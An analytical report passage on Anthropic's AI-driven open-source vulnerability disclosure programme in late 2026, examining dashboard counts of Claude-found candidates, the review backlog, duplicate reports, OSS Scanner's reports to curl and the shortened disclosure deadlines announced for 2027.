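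curl chose a remedy that needs no company's help. Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. All the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded", he wrote, and they wanted outsiders to help assess reports and check fixes. He did not expect the work per report to shrink, only that more people would share it. The price is that attackers get slightly more time to use a minor flaw before users have the fix. The policy covers most of what the project receives, since over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly judged to be below high severity.

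Stenberg posted all 45 of OSS Scanner's findings as public issues under this policy before the team had fixed them. That appears to break the service's confidentiality rule, although he mentions no complaint from Anthropic. If Anthropic enforced the rule, the curl team would have to choose between free scans and help from outside volunteers.

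## November and December 2026: the backlog grows and deadlines shorten

Anthropic next updated its disclosure dashboard on 2 November, 25 days after it launched OSS Scanner. In the month since the previous update, Claude had produced more than 8,500 new candidates and the outside firms had reviewed 253. The table compares Anthropic's November and October counts.

| Count | 2 October | 2 November | Change |
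|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 29,439 | 37,966 | +8,527 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,123 | 6,376 | +253 |
| Not reviewed | 23,316 | 31,590 | +8,274 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,333 | 1,862 | +529 |
| Reported directly | 4,824 | 3,225 | −1,599 |
| Total reported | 6,157 | 5,087 | −1,070 |
| Patched upstream | 516 | 629 | +113 |

The firms had judged 6,009 (94.2%) of the 6,376 reviewed candidates to be real. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects, up from 281 in May.

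The firms had now reviewed 17% of the candidates, down from 21% a month earlier. They would need more than ten years to review the rest at October's pace, or about 2.7 years at their pace between May and October.

### Why candidates rose and reviews fell

Anthropic has not explained either change. Claude found 89 new candidates a day in September and 275 a day in October. Newer models are a plausible cause of the increase, since the dashboard now counts candidates from "other Mythos-class models" as well as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic does not break the total down by model. Anthropic may also have paid for more scans.

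Some of the candidates could have come from OSS Scanner. The public issues that Stenberg opened for its reports to curl show that they have identifiers beginning "ANT-2026", like findings in the disclosure programme. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dashboard includes the scanner's reports.

The scanner probably doesn't account for most of the increase. It sent curl 68 findings, including ordinary bugs, and at that rate it would have had to scan about 125 projects in 25 days to produce 8,527. If the dashboard included its output, many new direct reports should also have appeared, but the figures allow for few. By 2 November the disclosure ledger had 1,654 entries marked as duplicates and 419 marked as withdrawn, according to EconoTimes. Even if Anthropic had subtracted all 2,073 from the direct reports, it could have added only 474 new ones to reach the total of 3,225. This reasoning fails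 if the scanner's agents discard most of what they find before reporting it, because the dashboard counts candidates before triage.

The drop in reviews is stranger. The firms had been reviewing about 30 candidates a day, which would have made roughly 930 over the month, but the total rose by only 253. Some of the shortfall may be due to Anthropic removing older findings from the total, as it seems to have done between August and November.

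The firms may also have been busy for much of October reporting flaws they had already confirmed, since they write the reports and notify the maintainers. Reports to maintainers after a firm's review rose from between six and seven a day to 17. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with both numbers.

In October, reviewing fell by almost three-quarters, but the number of reviewed reports nearly tripled (unless Anthropic moved some older direct reports into this count). Anthropic could report more flaws while reviewing fewer because thousands of confirmed flaws were already waiting. Its dashboard still describes human triage and review as "the rate limiting step" on disclosure, but the October figures suggest that this explanation for the backlog doesn't hold from month to month.

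### Up to 4,147 confirmed flaws without a report

Subtracting the 1,862 reviewed reports from the 6,009 confirmed findings leaves 4,147, slightly fewer than the roughly 4,300 estimated for October. Anthropic acknowledges this queue and again blames "capacity limitations".

The real queue is shorter than 4,147, though nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much. The confirmed findings include known bugs and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, which Anthropic may never report. A firm may also have confirmed a flaw that Anthropic had already reported directly. The dashboard would then count that report under direct reports, and the flaw would wrongly remain in the 4,147.

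More reviewers would only lengthen this queue. Even at October's pace, which was much faster than before, Anthropic would need about eight months to report all 4,147.

Very few of these flaws seem to be in the disclosure ledger. The dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 ledger findings, only six more than the number reported after review. Anthropic says the ledger lists findings it has reported or plans to report. It probably adds a finding only when it is about to send the report, so it may still plan to report the other 4,100. Nine of the ten newest entries had a commitment date of 31 October, and Anthropic had reported all nine by 2 November.

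The delay before Anthropic computes a hash weakens the ledger as a check on the backlog, because the hash offers no protection for the months a flaw has already spent waiting. Anthropic could compute and publish the hash on the day a firm confirms a flaw without revealing anything to attackers.

### A third of the direct reports should not have counted

Direct reports fell by 1,599, or 33%, from October because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates of its own findings, along with some findings it had withdrawn. If Anthropic sent any new reports that month, it removed more than 1,599 from the count.

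Duplicates are hard to avoid when a model searches by crashing programs, because one mistake in the code can cause crashes in several places. The dashboard lists a flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP under a line of code from the tool that detected the crash. Comparing only crash locations would miss some duplicates and merge some separate flaws. The number of public identifiers can also differ from the number of flaws. Anthropic lists two CVE numbers for a single buffer overflow in wolfSSL.

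Some of these mistakes took up maintainers' time. The count of acknowledged reports also fell, even though maintainers had another month to reply, so they must already have responded to a fair number of the reports that Anthropic removed. A duplicate is quicker to deal with than a new flaw once somebody recognises it, but if each of the 1,599 took a maintainer just half an hour, the total was about 800 hours.

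Anthropic did not announce a similar fall in the number of reports that a firm had reviewed. The 529 reports added that month may have hidden some duplicates among these too, but the difference suggests that the firms catch most of them. Paying experts to find duplicates is expensive, and a better program for comparing each new report with the old ones would probably have prevented much of the waste.

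The correction is much weaker evidence about false positives, because two reports of the same real flaw are both accurate. Withdrawals would be more worrying, and they rose by 174 between August and November. Even if all 174 had been false direct reports, they would have made up less than 4% of the October total. But a maintainer can dismiss a false report without Anthropic withdrawing it, so the share of direct reports that are false remains unknown.

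The correction also makes the patch rate look better. The rate rose from 8.4% of reported findings to 12.4%, but more than half of that rise comes from the smaller number of reports. With the October total of 6,157, the 629 patches would have been 10.2% of reported findings.

The gap that Garrity noticed in August between the dashboard's count of patches and the ledger's has also grown, from 219 to 412.

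### The new deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027. Reports it sends before then keep the old ones.

| Time allowed | Reports sent in 2026 | Reports sent from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before disclosing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Before disclosing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Before contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
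| Between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Before disclosing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

On 2 November, maintainers had not replied to 1,452 reports, or 29% of the total, up from 9% in May. Many of these reports were probably recent, but if maintainers keep answering this slowly, a lot of cases could go to outside coordinators, third parties that put the finder of a flaw in touch with the people who can fix it.

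Under Anthropic's new policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask to extend a deadline by 14 days. The company will also agree on a separate schedule for flaws that take unusually long to fix, such as those that require changing an internet standard or software that runs critical infrastructure.

Anthropic will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree about a flaw's severity. This could change many deadlines, because a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. The firms rated about three-quarters of the 1,868 findings in the November comparison high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only about half of the findings that Garrity examined in August. Most maintainers who lower a rating will do so honestly, since they already rated flaws lower before any deadline depended on it, but the policy gives overworked maintainers another reason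 to choose a lower rating.

### Why Anthropic expects others to find the same flaws

Anthropic argues that the old deadline relied on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug within a few months. It says neither still holds, because models now help write fixes and different models increasingly find the same bugs.

Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Maintainers had patched at least 18 flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, and Stenberg expected that somebody else would have found curl's 45, which gives the claim some outside support. Anthropic's own duplicates, which make up 23% of the ledger, are weaker evidence because models from the same family searching the same code will find the same flaws more often than outside researchers would.

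The assumption about fixes also has some support. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes an April message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, complaining of a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He added that maintainers on his projects were relying on similar tools to develop fixes.

If Anthropic is right about rediscovery, the flaws it has not reported are the bigger danger. The deadline runs from when the maintainer receives the report, and the policy sets no limit on how long Anthropic may take to send it, only an aim to notify maintainers "as soon as possible".

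If somebody else has a chance *r* of finding a flaw in any given month, the chance that they find it within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table uses an illustrative *r* of 5% and assumes that the maintainer releases a patch on the last day of the deadline.

| Wait before the report | Chance of rediscovery with 90 days to fix | Chance of rediscovery with 30 days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 5% |
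| Eight months | 43% | 37% |

The new deadline cuts the risk by nearly two-thirds for a flaw that Anthropic reports immediately. It reduces the risk only slightly for a flaw at the back of the queue of confirmed flaws, because most of the danger comes before anyone has told the maintainer. Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws, so the worst ones should not wait eight months. But nobody has checked most of the candidates, and a critical flaw among them may have waited longer.

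Rediscovery helps users if the other finder is a researcher who reports the flaw. But Anthropic can't know who will find it first, which is a good argument for both reporting and disclosing sooner.

### Can maintainers patch in 30 days?

A shorter deadline makes users safer mainly if it leads to earlier patches. If the deadline passes without a patch and the flaw is published, any attacker can learn about a flaw that only a few people might otherwise have found. Users can sometimes protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, but many will never read the notice.

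In October Anthropic sent maintainers 529 reviewed reports. If three-quarters were high or critical, as in the severity comparison, about 400 would have had a 30-day deadline under the new rules. Maintainers patched 113 flaws that month, including those from direct reports. Even if all 113 were serious, reviewed flaws, nearly 300 other serious flaws would have been on course to become public without a fix.

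This estimate is pessimistic because patches lag behind reports, Anthropic misses some patches, many maintainers would ask for the extra 14 days, and some would work faster with a shorter deadline. The serious flaws that maintainers had patched by May took two weeks on average to fix, so 30 days is realistic for a project that starts work straight away. But most of the serious flaws were still unpatched in May.

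In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) points out that maintainers lose two-thirds of the time they had to triage and fix a serious flaw and release the patch. Anthropic acknowledges that the shorter deadline may put more pressure on them. It promises to keep sending guidance with each report, and a patch where possible. Eligible maintainers can also apply for six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. This support should help maintainers write fixes, but volunteers with full-time jobs still have to test and release them in their spare time.

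In *Dear Open Source Developers*, the security writer Josh Bressers (2026) describes a different burden, the secrecy itself. A maintainer who is fixing a flaw in private can't use the project's public code repository or its automated tests, or ask the usual volunteers to review the change. Bressers argues that large companies have whole teams for this and still make mistakes, while open-source maintainers now do it unpaid, which he roughly estimates happens "100 times a month". He wants more projects to copy curl and handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start, though he admits he is speculating about the effects.

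On this view a shorter deadline is partly a relief, because the secrecy ends sooner. But Anthropic keeps minor flaws secret for 45 days and serious ones for 30, while curl and Bressers would not keep minor flaws secret at all. Anthropic's order makes sense if the aim is to fix the most dangerous flaws first, but less sense if secrecy is what wears maintainers out, since most reports to projects like curl are about minor flaws. A maintainer who agrees with Bressers can still publish the fix early, because the deadline limits only how long Anthropic will wait.

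Anthropic is also keeping its rule about agreeing on a pace with each project. If it follows the rule, a maintainer should rarely face ten 30-day deadlines at once. But the remaining flaws will wait at Anthropic, where no deadline applies and nobody can start fixing them. Projects with too few people may therefore wait longer to receive reports, even if the new policy shortens the wait after each report.

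### Serious reports that are already overdue

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing 90-day deadline. In June VulnCheck counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed it and another 168 that soon would. In November Anthropic gave the maintainers of software with overdue serious flaws another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports on the dashboard.

It did not say how many there are. In May, maintainers had not patched 455 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and all of those reports were at least 90 days old by 20 August. Maintainers have since fixed some of those flaws, and Anthropic has sent many more reports, so the number could be from a few dozen to several hundred.

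Holding back was probably the right decision in many of these cases, because publishing a critical flaw with no patch can do a lot of damage. But Anthropic did not strictly enforce the 90-day limit, so maintainers have some reason to doubt that it will enforce a 30-day one. The extra time runs out on 16 December for any maintainer it notified on the day of the announcement.

### Findings with no human review are exempt

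The new deadlines do not apply to AI-discovered findings that no person has reviewed, "such as those found by OSS Scanner". Zorz notes that the announcement does not specify which deadline applies to those findings. Under the terms Anthropic set at the scanner's launch, they have no deadline until Anthropic validates them.

The words "such as" extend the exemption beyond OSS Scanner. Direct reports made up 63% of everything Anthropic had sent to maintainers by 2 November, and the exemption would also cover any that its own staff had not checked. It's unclear whether these unchecked reports will keep the 90-day deadline or have none.

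A deadline on unchecked reports would be unfair, but attackers are just as likely to rediscover a real flaw whether or not a person has confirmed it. One project could have 30 days to fix a flaw while another has no deadline for an equally serious one, only because a firm had checked the first project's report. A project that enrols in OSS Scanner to get its findings sooner may also get more time to fix them.

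### 18,000 fixes inside Anthropic

In late November Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These fixes are separate from the open-source programme's patches and outnumber them by about 29 to 1.

The two numbers aren't comparable. A "security issue" inside a company could be a wrong setting, an outdated library or an account with too many permissions, any of which may take minutes to correct. EconoTimes does not give the period the fixes cover, how serious the issues were or whether Claude found them. The statement is still consistent with Anthropic's report in May that Claude Security's customers had patched flaws in their own code much faster than open-source volunteers had.

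### OSS Scanner after the launch

EconoTimes was still citing the 2 November counts at the end of November, and no newer dashboard figures had appeared by early December. Anthropic has not published the number of projects enrolled in OSS Scanner or the results of its scans.

curl's application offers a hint about demand. It was pull request number 1191 in the scanner's public repository, and it dates from the end of October, when the service was about three weeks old. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in one sequence, so maintainers and Anthropic's staff had opened up to 1,190 others by then. Some of these will have been questions, corrections or changes to a project's settings, and Anthropic will have turned some applicants down. Still, the repository had listed only nine projects two days after the launch, so interest seems to have grown quickly.

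If several hundred projects have joined and each receives about as many reports as curl did, OSS Scanner will send more unreviewed findings in its first round of scans than the disclosure programme sent directly in a year.
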